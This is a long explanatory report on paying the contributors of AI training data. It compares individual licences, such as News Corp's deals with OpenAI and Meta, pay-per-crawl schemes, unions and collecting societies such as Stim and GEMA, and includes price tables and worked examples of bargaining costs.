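# Paying the people behind AI training data: individual licences, collecting societies, unions and data cooperatives

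## What training data is and who can charge for it

Training data is the text, sound, images and records that a developer uses to set the parameters of an AI model, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Novelists, session musicians, staff reporters, forum posters, hospital patients and hourly annotators all supply some of it, but few of them are paid. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) examined 24 large data deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that seven paid the people who made the material. Whether the rest could charge depends first on how data enters a model and on what, if anything, they own.

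### How data gets into a model

A new model starts with random parameters and produces gibberish. The developer gives it a passage, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this step with a line from Jane Austen.

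Pretraining repeats this exercise over as much material as the developer can gather, most of it from the open web. Scraped pages made up 82% of the training mix, by weight, for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. "Publicly available" sometimes means only that the material can be reached online. For example, the Pile, an open dataset used to train a number of language models, included 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Volume matters more than any single item at this stage, so a contributor with only one item is in a weak position.

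Fine-tuning, or post-training, continues adjusting the model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions or good summaries. Developers commission many of these examples. Mercor, for instance, finds domain experts to write specialised ones for AI labs. The boundary with pretraining is blurry. Apple began training its foundation models on bulk web text and moved over several stages to better, longer and licensed material, so a developer may well want a licence for pretraining too, at least for its more selective stages.

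Retrieval happens after training and does not change the model's parameters. For example, when a user asks which show won the drama Emmy in 2024, the chatbot writes a search query, retrieves the full text of a few news articles, and uses them as context for its answer. A Hungarian news publisher's lawsuit against Google, the first generative AI copyright case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, concerns both training and retrieval. Szpunar (2026) analyses them separately in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, the independent advice that the court receives before it rules.

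Paying for training data means paying for the use of works in pretraining and fine-tuning. Retrieval is a separate use to price, since a developer can at least count how often it fetched an article, but contracts often cover both. Amazon's licence from the *New York Times*, for example, covers both training and summaries on the Alexa assistant.

Copyright owners have a basis for claims over AI training because it involves copying their works. Developers building a dataset download works, move them between storage systems, convert their format and make filtered versions, and the Copyright Office considers that these steps clearly involve the right of reproduction. Whether the finished model also contains copies is more contentious. Google told the Office that it does not. Meta cited research estimating that one model had memorised about one percent of its training data. The Office pointed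 out that the dataset in that research held over 200 million documents, so one percent may not be trivial.

### Who the contributors are

A novelist or composer starts in the strongest legal position. Copyright gives her the exclusive right to copy the work, distribute it, perform or display it in public and adapt it, so unless an exception applies she owns something the developer needs. What she owns is the wording or the melody; the facts and ideas in the work are free for anyone to take. In practice she has often handed the rights to a publisher or a label. Then the developer bargains with the publisher, and so does she, over her cut. HarperCollins, when it licensed non-fiction titles to Microsoft, split the fee evenly with the authors. (Music is messier still, because a recorded song usually carries one copyright in the composition and another in the recording, often with different owners.)

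In the United States and Britain, the copyright in work that employees produce on the job generally belongs to the employer from the start. American lawyers call this work made for hire, and film studios get the same result with screenwriters by contract. A staff reporter therefore usually has nothing to license to an AI developer, and instead negotiates with her employer over her pay and what it may do with her work. The results vary widely. News Corp's licence to OpenAI gave its journalists no share, while at *Le Monde* union pressure won the journalists 25% of the revenue from AI licensing.

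Someone who has answered questions on Reddit for ten years usually still owns the copyright in the answers. But this does her little good, because she accepted terms of service that gave the platform broad rights to reuse them, and it can sell the whole archive without asking her. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, put Reddit's income from data licences at $203 million by early 2024 and its payments to the volunteers who wrote the posts at zero. She could in principle bargain with the platform, but it wrote the contract and can change it. Google, Snap, X and Meta have been changing their terms even though the US Federal Trade Commission warned that such changes may count as deceptive.

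People who write or label examples for an hourly wage usually sign away any rights in the output before they produce it. They bargain over the rate, usually with the labour platform that hired them rather than the AI lab that uses the data. Unlike a novelist whose book is already in many copies of a web crawl, they can still withhold their data, because they have not produced it yet. If enough of them turn down shifts, the lab goes without it.

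Some training data comes from people who never set out to make anything, such as drivers, patients and phone users whose movements, scans and clicks end up in a dataset. Copyright does not cover a bare record of behaviour. In Europe these people have data protection law instead, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets them see the data an organisation holds about them, object to some uses and, in some circumstances, demand deletion. None of these rights lets them charge for the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that the GDPR gives these rights to individuals without a mechanism for collective action or trade. The protection also lapses once the holder has properly anonymised the records, and there is a market for anonymised records. Tempus, an American health-data company, for example, licenses patient and genomic data for training medical models.

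The other party is the hospital, carmaker or app that holds the record. Sometimes it is the AI developer itself, as when OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes billions of small exchanges of data for services, each too minor for anyone to negotiate over.

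One person can occupy several of these positions in a day. A reporter might file a story, argue on Reddit over lunch and drive home in a car that logs the trip. The union that represents her in the newsroom has no standing to bargain over her Reddit posts or her driving data.

### Why information is hard to sell

Suppose every contributor held a clean title to her data. Selling it would still be awkward.

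Data, unlike oil, is nonrival, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves just as much for others. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) gives the examples of a person's location history, medical records and driving data, which many firms can use at once. For society as a whole, this is an argument for wide use. The paper finds that firms may hoard data anyway, for fear of competitors, and that giving consumers the property rights can come close to the best outcome, because consumers will weigh their privacy against the gains from selling broadly. Nonrivalry also benefits sellers who control the copies, since they can license the same data repeatedly. Shutterstock, for example, has licensed its stock images to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple.

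A data producer who can't stop others from reselling her data may not recover the cost of making it. In a competitive market, sellers undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit, which is almost nothing for a digital file. Suppose a small team spends $100,000 recording a speech dataset that ten labs would each buy for $20,000. If only the team can supply it, the team takes in $200,000. But if one buyer resells copies, the team has to compete with a seller that has no recording costs to recover and profits at any price above the cost of sending a file. The team must then match that price or sell nothing more, so it won't recover the $100,000 unless it had already sold enough copies.

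Vincent and colleagues base their case for collective bargaining on the difficulty of earning a return from producing information. They argue that producers must restrict its spread through intellectual property, secrecy or market power, or else governments must pay for its production, as they do for much basic research. They expect AI to weaken these restrictions because it makes public information easier to exploit, including the parts of protected works that copyright doesn't cover.

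How far this applies to a copyrighted novel is debatable. Nobody else may sell copies of it, so no reseller can lawfully undercut the author. But a developer rarely needs that particular novel. It needs a lot of good prose, which it can also get from thousands of other novels, public-domain books and free collections such as Common Crawl. The price a developer will pay for one work therefore tends towards the value the model would lose without it, which is very little for most works. On this logic, a contributor will be paid well if she is hard to replace or sells jointly with the people who could replace her.

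Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) identified a separate obstacle, now known as the information paradox. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to pay for it. Vincent and colleagues cite this paradox alongside the falling price, but it would remain even with a single seller. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the version for training data the verification paradox. It is worse than the original, because a lab that inspects a dataset can keep a perfect copy. The lab also cannot tell from inspecting the data whether the seller had the right to sell it. This makes it hard to avoid middlemen who can vouch for the data's quality and the seller's rights, and they add to the cost of every deal.

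### When a developer needs permission

Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission or payment. Section 107 of the Copyright Act mentions purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Courts decide case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. As of 5 November, they had not settled whether AI training is fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

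Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, *Exception or limitation for text and data mining*, allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use. For online material, rightsholders make this rights reservation, or opt-out, by machine-readable or similar means. A rightsholder who does not opt out in effect permits the copying.

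One question in the Hungarian case is whether the exception covers the training of language models, but Szpunar advised the court not to answer it because it is hypothetical in that case. The opt-out also has practical problems. *Key Issues* (2026), an outline by the licensing non-profit Creative Commons for a European Commission consultation, lists the lack of an agreed standard for reserving rights and the lack of respect for existing tools such as robots.txt, the file a website uses to tell crawlers which pages to avoid.

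### The routes to payment

Contributors who hold a right, or can at least stop supplying data or work, have four main ways to get paid. An individual licence is a contract between one rightsholder and one AI developer. A collective management organisation (CMO), such as a society that collects royalties when a bar plays music, licenses many rightsholders' works together, typically through a blanket licence that covers the whole repertoire for one fee. In union bargaining, employees negotiate with their employer over pay and what happens to their work. A data cooperative belongs to its members, pools their data, and decides who may use it and on what terms.

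Two other positions would remove the bargaining. One is that training should be free or nearly free. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief with funding from Meta, Biga (2026) argues that copyright still protects creators against what a model generates, and that the training stage is not necessarily the best place to protect them. He accepts the EU opt-out as a compromise with some economic cost.

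The other is a levy, a payment fixed by law for a use that needs no permission. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that companies selling access to AI models in the EU pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund. In exchange, rightsholders would lose the opt-out for publicly available content. The scheme would not cover paywalled material or retrieval.

The routes differ most in what each side is left with if talks fail, which economists call its outside option. The last column of the table shows the contributors' outside option.

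| Route | Who bargains | With whom | Over what | What they can threaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | One rightsholder, often a publisher, label or platform | One AI developer | Permission to train on a catalogue, and often access to material off the open web | An infringement suit; an opt-out in the EU; no access to the archive |
| Collective management organisation | The CMO, for all the rightsholders it represents | AI developers | A blanket licence and its fee | Refusal of the whole repertoire at once; suits on behalf of many owners |
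| Union bargaining | A union, for employees who mostly own no copyright | Employers such as newspapers and studios | Pay, a share of licence income, limits on AI use of the work | A strike, which stops new work but leaves the archive with the employer |
| Data cooperative | The cooperative, for its members | AI developers, or platforms that hold members' data | Who may use the pooled data, for what and at what price | Withholding future data; withdrawing consent where the law allows |
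| Levy | Nobody, once the law is in force; lobbyists before that | Legislators | The rate, and how the fund divides the money | Nothing beyond enforcement of the debt; paywalls keep content out of the scheme |
| Free training | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing at the training stage | Suits over outputs that copy a work; secrecy and paywalls |

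## The case for individual licensing

The owner of a catalogue knows better than a regulator or a collecting society what is in it, what it cost to make, who else wants it and which uses would hurt the rest of her business. She can refuse a buyer or negotiate conditions, for example by licensing ten years of back issues for training while keeping this week's stories for subscribers. When enough owners and developers bargain like this, their deals establish market prices, as they do for film rights and stock photographs, so no legislature has to set them.

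This is roughly the position of the American copyright lobby. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, rejects the idea that licences hold AI back. The Copyright Alliance, the lobby group he heads, keeps a running list of deals, *AI Licensing* (2025), and presents it as proof of "robust and expanding" markets. Such a list is also useful in court, because one of the four fair use factors is the effect on the work's market, and an owner can more easily claim lost licence fees if other owners are collecting them.

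The lack of new law is also a practical argument for licensing. In March 2026 the British government dropped its plan for a training exception with an opt-out and said it no longer had a preferred option. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) sees licensing emerging as the pragmatic alternative, since neither Parliament nor the courts have settled the matter.

Refusal seems to have some effect. In August 2026, digital media executives were still saying that Anthropic considered its use of publishers' content fair use and had no plans to license any, and publishers kept blocking its crawlers. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, Anthropic signed its first paid licence with a digital news publisher, the Associated Press, that November. But the deal covered live polling data for election night. Polling figures are facts, so Anthropic was probably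 paying for a fast and reliable feed. The deal is therefore weak evidence of whether it would pay to train on an archive.

Some buyers are also hard to refuse. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, alleges in a lawsuit that it cannot keep its articles out of Google's AI summaries and still appear normally in Google's search results. Google calls the claims meritless. If Penske is right, a publisher that depends on search traffic can refuse most AI developers but not Google.

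### How a deal is built

News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, has signed two of the largest news licences, one with OpenAI in 2024 and one with Meta in 2026. Together they include most of the terms that publishers and AI companies negotiate.

The contract first has to define its scope. The Meta deal covers News Corp's American and British content. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) quotes the *Journal*'s report that Meta may retrieve new articles for its users and train on other material, such as the archives. One fee therefore pays for two different uses, and an outsider can't tell how much of it is for training.

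A licence's duration matters less for training than for retrieval. News Corp licensed its content to OpenAI for five years and to Meta for at least three. Once a retrieval licence expires, the developer can no longer fetch the articles. The developer must also stop making new copies when a training licence expires, but the model has already been trained on the old ones and keeps its parameters unless the contract says otherwise. At renewal, the owner is mostly selling what she has published since.

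Most licences are non-exclusive, which suits data because one company's use of it doesn't prevent another's. Exclusivity costs extra, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who list the News Corp–OpenAI deal as exclusive. But News Corp licensed content to Meta less than two years later, so whatever exclusivity OpenAI bought did not exclude one of its main competitors.

OpenAI pays News Corp partly in cash and partly in API credits, which are prepaid use of OpenAI's models in News Corp's own software. A dollar of credit is worth less than a dollar of cash to a publisher that would not otherwise have bought the service. Credits also tie the seller to the buyer, because a newsroom that builds OpenAI's models into its systems will find it expensive to switch. The headline figure of a mixed deal is therefore somewhat higher than the deal's value to the publisher.

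Licence payments can be fixed, variable or both. OpenAI pays People Inc., the magazine publisher formerly called Dotdash Meredith, a fixed fee plus a variable amount. An executive quoted in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) described People Inc.'s arrangement with Meta as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Amazon pays Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express* in Britain, according to use. Payment by use gives the publisher a share of the gains if the AI product succeeds, while a flat fee protects it if the product fails.

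Owners also attach conditions unrelated to the fee. HarperCollins limited how much of a book's text Microsoft's model may reproduce word for word. Reddit wants chatbots to credit its users' posts and send people to the site. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button in the chatbot's answer, so that someone looking for a plumber can request a quote through Yelp. These terms are the best evidence for the claim that owners know their own business, since no general tariff would have included a button for requesting quotes.

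### What buyers have paid

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas sort the payments by what the buyer is paying for. The developer pays for each book, track or minute of video under per-unit pricing. Large deals usually take the form of aggregate licensing, where the developer pays a fee for access to a whole archive or feed for a limited time. It can also pay a firm such as Scale AI to label or clean data, or commission new data from experts at an hourly rate plus the platform's margin. Platforms also get data in exchange for free services, and free public datasets such as Common Crawl hold down what anyone else can charge.

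Most of the prices below come from their survey; the figure for Meta is the *Journal*'s.

| Seller and buyer | Material | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | Current and archived journalism | Over $250 million for five years, in cash and credits |
| News Corp, Meta | US and UK journalism | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| Reddit, Google | Continuous feed of users' posts | About $60 million a year |
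| *New York Times*, Amazon | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.), OpenAI | Magazine archives | At least $16 million a year |
| Shutterstock, several developers | Stock images and video | $25–30 million per deal |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 per title |
| Video makers, OpenAI and Meta | Unpublished footage | $1–4 per minute |
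| Independent labels, European music generators | Recorded tracks | €0.30–2.00 per track |
| Freepik, unnamed AI firms | About 200 million stock images | 2–4 cents per image |

Licence prices have ranged from a few cents for a Freepik image to the $5,000 HarperCollins got for a book. Microsoft was buying selected non-fiction from HarperCollins, where a particular title might matter. Freepik's buyers wanted hundreds of millions of images and would hardly miss any one of them.

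Developers would not pay the HarperCollins price of $5,000 a book at the scale of pretraining. The Pile dataset contained 196,640 pirated books, which would have cost about $983 million at that price. A developer facing that bill would license fewer books, negotiate a lower price, or rely on fair use. The HarperCollins price is for a modest number of chosen titles, so an author can't conclude from it that her novel is worth $5,000 to every lab.

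Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call their picture "incomplete but representative", though "incomplete" is more clearly justified than "representative". They worked from announcements, company filings and press reports. Large companies with shareholders are the most likely to announce a deal, while small deals and failed negotiations are less likely to appear in these sources. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) cites a 2024 report that OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. News Corp got ten times the top of that range.

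Large publishers continued to sign AI licences in 2026. Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and the *New Yorker*, joined Meta's list of partners in November on undisclosed terms. People Inc. reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. News Corp's two licences together bring in up to about $100 million a year, roughly 1% of its revenue, which was $2.28 billion in its latest quarter. But licensing an existing archive costs almost nothing, so nearly all of that income is profit. Rob Kelly, who tracks these deals, argues in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that $50 million of licensing income could exceed what most of News Corp's publications earn.

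Kelly's count also shows the market moving away from training. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included it, but by September 2026 only 40% to 50% emphasised it, and retrieval was catching up. The growing number of deals is therefore not evidence of growing demand for training data.

Reddit's experience suggests that a good first price may not last. Its licences with Google and OpenAI are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and investors expected more. On 30 July 2026 it reported its second-quarter results without a new data deal, and the next day its shares fell 21%, their worst day since it went public (The Straits Times, *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, 2026). Revenue had risen 61%, mostly from advertising. Reddit's executives say they are still talking to partners and considering traffic as well as fees.

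### Warner and Suno

Music started differently, with record labels suing before they licensed. In 2024 the three majors, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, whose models generate songs from text prompts, for copyright infringement. Warner settled with both in 2025. Under its settlement, Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one with the labels on fully licensed material. It launched the resulting v6 models in 2026.

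A training licence does not change a model that has already been trained, and shutting down Suno's old model solved that problem. An ordinary news licence does not affect the developer's earlier models. Warner could ask for more because Suno was a small company whose only product faced lawsuits from all three major record labels.

The main source on payment is a staff note by Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, reported in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. Warner's artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers. Kyncl describes this as the first time they can earn from people making music as well as listening to it, and he expects similar income from Spotify, Udio, Klay and Stability. Axios reports no percentage or formula for dividing the money, so outsiders can't yet work out what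 a given songwriter will get. But a share of subscription revenue grows with the product, unlike the one-off payments of €0.30 to €2.00 per track that independent labels have accepted.

Whether an artist must consent is a separate question from whether she gets paid. When announcing the settlement, Warner promised that artists and songwriters would control whether and how their names, voices, likenesses and compositions are used in new AI-generated music. That promise covers the model's output. Training on a recording requires permission from its owner, often the label, which can give it without asking the artist unless her contract says otherwise. An artist might therefore be able to stop Suno's customers from imitating her voice and still have her albums in the training data.

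Axios sees the settlements as proof of how much leverage labels have over AI startups, "especially when they band together". This complicates the case for individual licensing. Warner signed its own contract, but it did so after three competitors had sued the same defendants at about the same time. It is also suing Anthropic, alongside Sony. Kyncl calls licensing Warner's most effective lever but insists that litigation and legislation still matter.

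### The cost of a small deal

The main objection to individual licensing is that a contract costs about the same to negotiate whether the catalogue is large or small. A musician who owns all the rights in 150 tracks would earn €300 from a training licence at the top independent price of €2.00 per track, and €45 at €0.30. If a lawyer charges €250 an hour and needs four hours to read and amend the contract, the musician's legal bill would be €1,000. She would need 500 tracks to cover that at the higher price, and more than 3,300 at the lower one.

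The developer has the same problem. Suppose it wants 100,000 tracks and has to get them from musicians like her. It needs 667 contracts. If each costs it €1,000 too, it spends €667,000 on paperwork to buy music priced at no more than €200,000. Both sides would be better off with a deal at some price in the middle, if only the deal were free to make, and neither will bother. (She could sign without a lawyer, but then she gives up the control over terms that was supposed to be the point of negotiating for herself.)

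The cost hardly matters to News Corp, so developers start with the biggest catalogues, and many stop there. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive interviewed by the Reuters Institute, says OpenAI appears to sign about one news deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, and Google signs a handful more. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers suffer most. They lack the lawyers that big publishers have, and being discovered doesn't compensate them as it does small publishers, which mostly want people to find them.

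### Marketplaces and pay-per-crawl

Defenders of individual licensing reply that technology can reduce the cost of making a contract. If an owner can state her terms once, in machine-readable form, and any developer can accept them without negotiating, a €300 licence becomes worth arranging. There are several ways to do this.

Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in 2025, lets a website publish machine-readable terms for what bots may do and at what price, which robots.txt cannot do. The organisation behind it also runs a collective, which belongs with the collecting societies. Pay-per-crawl systems charge AI crawlers for access. When a crawler requests a page, the site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that sits between the site and its visitors, responds with a price, and the crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay. Cloudflare and the startup TollBit both offer this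 type of service and collect the money for the site.

A marketplace also matches buyers with sellers. Microsoft has recruited the Associated Press, USA Today Co. and People Inc. as launch partners for its Publisher Content Marketplace, and Amazon is trying a similar approach. Other schemes pay by formula instead of setting a price. ProRata, which puts an AI search box on publishers' websites, promises half of the advertising revenue to the publishers whose articles went into an answer. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Perplexity has set aside $42.5 million to share among publishers based on how often people visit their content, how often it appears in search results and how often Perplexity's AI agent uses it.

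Publishers have been promised more money than they are known to have received. ProRata has agreements covering almost 1,500 publications, but Kelly said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, its publishers had not been paid yet. Perplexity's $42.5 million is the size of the pool, not the amount publishers have received. Yahoo became the first licensee of a collective pay-by-use scheme only in November, according to Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. Most of these systems are about a year old or younger, so the lack of payments doesn't show that they cannot work, but they are not yet evidence that small owners can earn a meaningful sum.

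They also fit retrieval much better than training. A chatbot may fetch a popular article thousands of times, and the site can charge for each fetch, whereas a training crawler needs the page only once. If a site with 10,000 articles charged one cent per page, a developer collecting training data would owe it $100, and a developer that already had the pages from an older crawl would owe nothing. A much higher price would help only if the developer could not find similar text elsewhere.

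Enforcement is the other weak point. A site can charge a bot only if the bot identifies itself accurately. Reddit has sued Anthropic for allegedly accessing its site more than 100,000 times after being asked to stop, and Anthropic disputes the claims. Machine-readable terms make it cheaper to strike a deal with a willing buyer, but the small owner's only recourse against an unwilling one is still a lawsuit she cannot afford.

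### When bargaining keeps material available

Licence fees reward people for past work and may also determine whether they continue it. If people read a chatbot's summary instead of visiting a site, the site loses advertising income, and its owner may close it or restrict access. Developers would then lose material they could have used to train future models. Voluntary deals could prevent this, since both sides gain from keeping a useful site open.

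A recent proposal in American legal scholarship divides publishers by what they would do without licence income. On this view, university researchers and government agencies would carry on because their funding does not depend on readers' clicks, and a newspaper with millions of subscribers would carry on too. A specialist forum for audio engineers, built up by volunteers over decades, might not, because its income is stable enough for now but less varied than a large media company's. A middle group of publishers has slipping income but is in no immediate danger.

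Under the proposal, the law would step in only if three conditions hold: the material is demonstrably valuable for training, it makes sense for the owner to withdraw it if nobody pays, and the cost of bargaining prevents a deal. The owner could then use a standard non-exclusive licence or decline it and negotiate privately. The price would aim to cover the cost of keeping the site open, such as hosting, moderation and a few staff, and would not try to measure the material's value to a model. Owners would still withdraw their material if the price were too low, and developers would avoid the scheme if it were too high. The licence would not be open to everyone, because owners who now publish freely might restrict access to qualify for payment.

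On this analysis, individual bargaining works best for the owners who need it least. When the *New York Times* blocks crawlers and sues OpenAI, it is raising its price, and Amazon's payments to it of $20–25 million a year suggest that this can work. The *Times* would have kept publishing without that income, but the forum might not have, and AI companies won't negotiate with it individually.

There are two reasons to doubt this division. First, large publishers may be less secure than it assumes. Penske says its income from shopping links has fallen by more than a third since the end of 2024, as Google sends it fewer readers. Second, someone has to decide which forums are valuable. Losing one site about microphones would barely affect a general-purpose model but might considerably affect one built for sound engineers, so the same forum could pass the test for one developer and fail it for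 another.

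## The case for collective management organisations

A musician with 150 tracks and an AI developer that wants 100,000 cannot afford to negotiate individual contracts. The music business faced this problem long before AI, and a bar now pays a collecting society once a year instead of contacting the owner of every song it plays. Collective management organisations (CMOs) want to license training data in the same way.

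### How a music royalty society works

Stim, a Swedish collecting society founded in 1923, represents more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers. It works in much the same way as collecting societies in other countries.

A songwriter who joins a collecting society authorises it to license her works for whole categories of use, such as concerts, radio and television. She gives up control over which stations may play a song, but she also avoids the work of deciding for each one.

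A user then buys a blanket licence, usually at a published rate tied to something easy to measure. In December 2026 Stim and IFPI Sweden, the record labels' trade body, launched one for podcasters, though it excludes recordings from Sony and Warner. According to The News International's *Sweden launches one-stop music license for podcasts* (2026), it costs 4.6 öre, about half a US cent, per streamed minute of music, and less at high volumes. A podcaster who puts three minutes of music in an episode and gets 10,000 streams would owe at most SEK 1,380, or roughly $140, without contacting any label or publisher. Some rates don't depend on usage. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which licenses the photocopying and scanning of published text, charges a business according to its industry and how many professional staff it employs, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains.

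Next, the society finds out what people played. Streaming services report every stream, but bars and hairdressers don't, so societies estimate their use from samples. Matching the reports to owners takes a lot of work, because one song may have four writers and three publishers in different countries. Stim, Germany's GEMA and Britain's PRS share a company, ICE, that does this for online music. It handled about €1.2 billion in 2025.

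Finally, the society deducts its costs and pays its members and the foreign societies whose members wrote some of the songs. Stim took in SEK 3.1 billion in 2025 and paid out SEK 2.7 billion, according to its *When the value of music is challenged, we must drive development* (2026). Costs probably explain only part of the gap, because payments lag behind the use of the music. GEMA's schedule of payments for 1 July 2026, *Informationen zu den Ausschüttungen Online zum 01.07.2026* (2026), lists Spotify streams from the last quarter of 2025 and Beatport usage from as far back as 2022.

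### One contract instead of a million

If 100,000 songwriters each negotiated with ten AI developers, they would need a million contracts. Through a collecting society, each songwriter and each developer would sign once, for a total of 100,010 contracts.

Besen, Kirby and Salop made the economic case in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Collectives* (1992). Much of the cost of licensing hardly grows with the number of works. A society that already negotiates with a radio station, checks its playlists and employs lawyers can add one more song for almost no extra cost. The developer that needs 667 contracts to get 100,000 tracks would spend €667,000 on them, or €6.67 a track, for music that sells for €2.00 at best. If a single contract with a society cost it €50,000 in legal fees, it would spend €0.50 a track. That is still too much for the cheapest tracks, which sell for €0.30, but it is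 workable for those that sell for €2.00, and the next developer can sign much the same contract.

Collective management also makes enforcement cheaper. A songwriter who finds her lyrics in a chatbot's answer will rarely hire a lawyer over one song, but a society can spread the cost of a lawsuit across its members. GEMA sued the song generator Suno, and in July 2026 a Munich court found that Suno had infringed copyright in six songs, according to *Tysk dom mot AI-musik kan få globala konsekvenser* (Colliander, 2026).

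Merges added a political argument in *Contracting into Liability Rules* (1996). A society, like a levy, replaces the owner's power to refuse with a price. But with a society, people who deal with each other year after year set that price, and they can revise it when the business changes, which legislatures seldom do. His argument depends on owners having strong rights, because a user who can take the work for nothing has no reason to buy a licence, however easy it is to arrange.

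The economies of scale also tend to leave one society in control of most of a country's repertoire, so competition law limits how it can sell a blanket licence.

Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, argue that CMOs are uniquely equipped to license AI uses while courts and legislators are still working out what copyright covers. The Copyright Clearance Center, which hosts their paper, sells collective licences itself. Their argument is plausible for contracts and lawsuits, but societies' methods for setting and dividing fees don't carry over to AI so easily. When a radio station plays a song, someone can count the play and match it to the song. Training has no equivalent, since the developer uses every song together to make a model. A society therefore has to invent both a basis for the fee and a rule for dividing it.

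### Stim's AI licence

Stim launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music in September 2025. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose customers make covers and AI-generated songs.

Songfox pays through a "mix of licensing fees and revenue shares", Simon Gozzi, Stim's head of business development, told Desmarais in *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*. He said that artists would also get an upfront payment when a developer trains on their works. The developer therefore pays something before it has any customers and more if it finds them. Stim has announced no rates, so outsiders cannot compare them with the per-track rates independent labels have accepted.

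Stim's *License for AI services* also requires a developer to get a new licence when it retrains its model or trains a new version. This fixes a weakness of ordinary training licences, which bring in money only once even though the model keeps what it learned. Songfox's customers may put their songs on streaming services, but need a separate agreement to use them in films, broadcasts or big advertising campaigns. The developer must also label the songs as AI-generated and ensure they don't erode the royalty pool that pays for conventional music. It is hard to see how a small start-up could guarantee this once its customers have uploaded their songs to Spotify.

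The pilot covers very little music. Stim normally licenses only compositions, but developers also need recordings, so Stim limited the pilot to rightsholders who owned both and whom it had consulted individually. According to Stim's *What should I do if I want my music to be included*, a writer who joins later will also need consent from her co-writers and whoever owns the recording. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* adds that participants must distribute their music through Cora Music, Stim's subscription-music subsidiary.

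In May 2026 Stim's members voted to create a separate category of rights for AI. According to Stim (2026), the category has included all members since 1 June, but a work can go into an AI licence only after its creator approves that particular work. Stim still watches over the AI rights of members who do nothing, and members can withdraw those rights from Stim and manage them themselves.

This is a much stricter form of consent than societies ask for elsewhere, and it makes the licence less useful to AI developers. A radio station buys a blanket licence so that it can play almost anything without checking. An AI developer gets access only to a list of approved songs, which grows only as fast as songwriters fill in forms. But a songwriter who dislikes AI music can keep her work out without leaving the society. Warner promised its artists a say over AI versions of their voices and songs, but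 Stim also gives its members a say over training.

Stim has two rules for dividing the money. The rule for training payments splits them equally among all the works in the licence. If a developer paid SEK 1 million to train on 20,000 works, each would earn SEK 50, whether it was a Eurovision winner or a demo that nobody has streamed. Equal shares are easy to calculate, and they are not obviously unfair, since a model may learn as much from an obscure song as from a famous one. But a writer of 200 short jingles gets 200 shares, and the owner of a famous catalogue has a reason to stay out and negotiate separately, as Warner did.

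Stim divides payments for the songs that customers generate according to attribution, an estimate of which works influenced each output and by how much. Licensees must hire an approved provider, such as the start-up Sureel, to make these estimates, and for now licensees report them to Stim monthly. Stim calls the technology relatively new and untested. Where it produces no reliable estimate, Stim divides the money according to how the AI service used the works in training.

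Stim does not appear to have announced any payout yet. In May 2026 its chair called the launch groundbreaking without saying what it had earned. *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, Stim's announcement on the website of CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, describes "stress-testing" the framework with two start-ups and a deliberately limited repertoire. So far, the pilot shows that a society can write a detailed AI licence and get one small company to sign it.

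### GEMA's 30%

GEMA published its licensing model in September 2024, a year before Stim signed Songfox. GEMA's *Two components* confirms the widely reported price of 30% of all net income that a provider earns from its generative model or system. A provider that earns little or nothing owes a minimum royalty that depends on how much music the model produces.

"Net" could mean after sales tax alone, or after the provider's costs as well. If a customer pays €10 a month and GEMA takes 30% of that after sales tax, it gets somewhat less than €3. If the provider could also deduct €6 of computing costs first, GEMA would get well under half as much. GEMA mentions a share of subscription fees, which suggests the first reading. Either way, a developer that trains on recordings has to pay the labels on top of the 30%, because GEMA represents composers, lyricists and their publishers.

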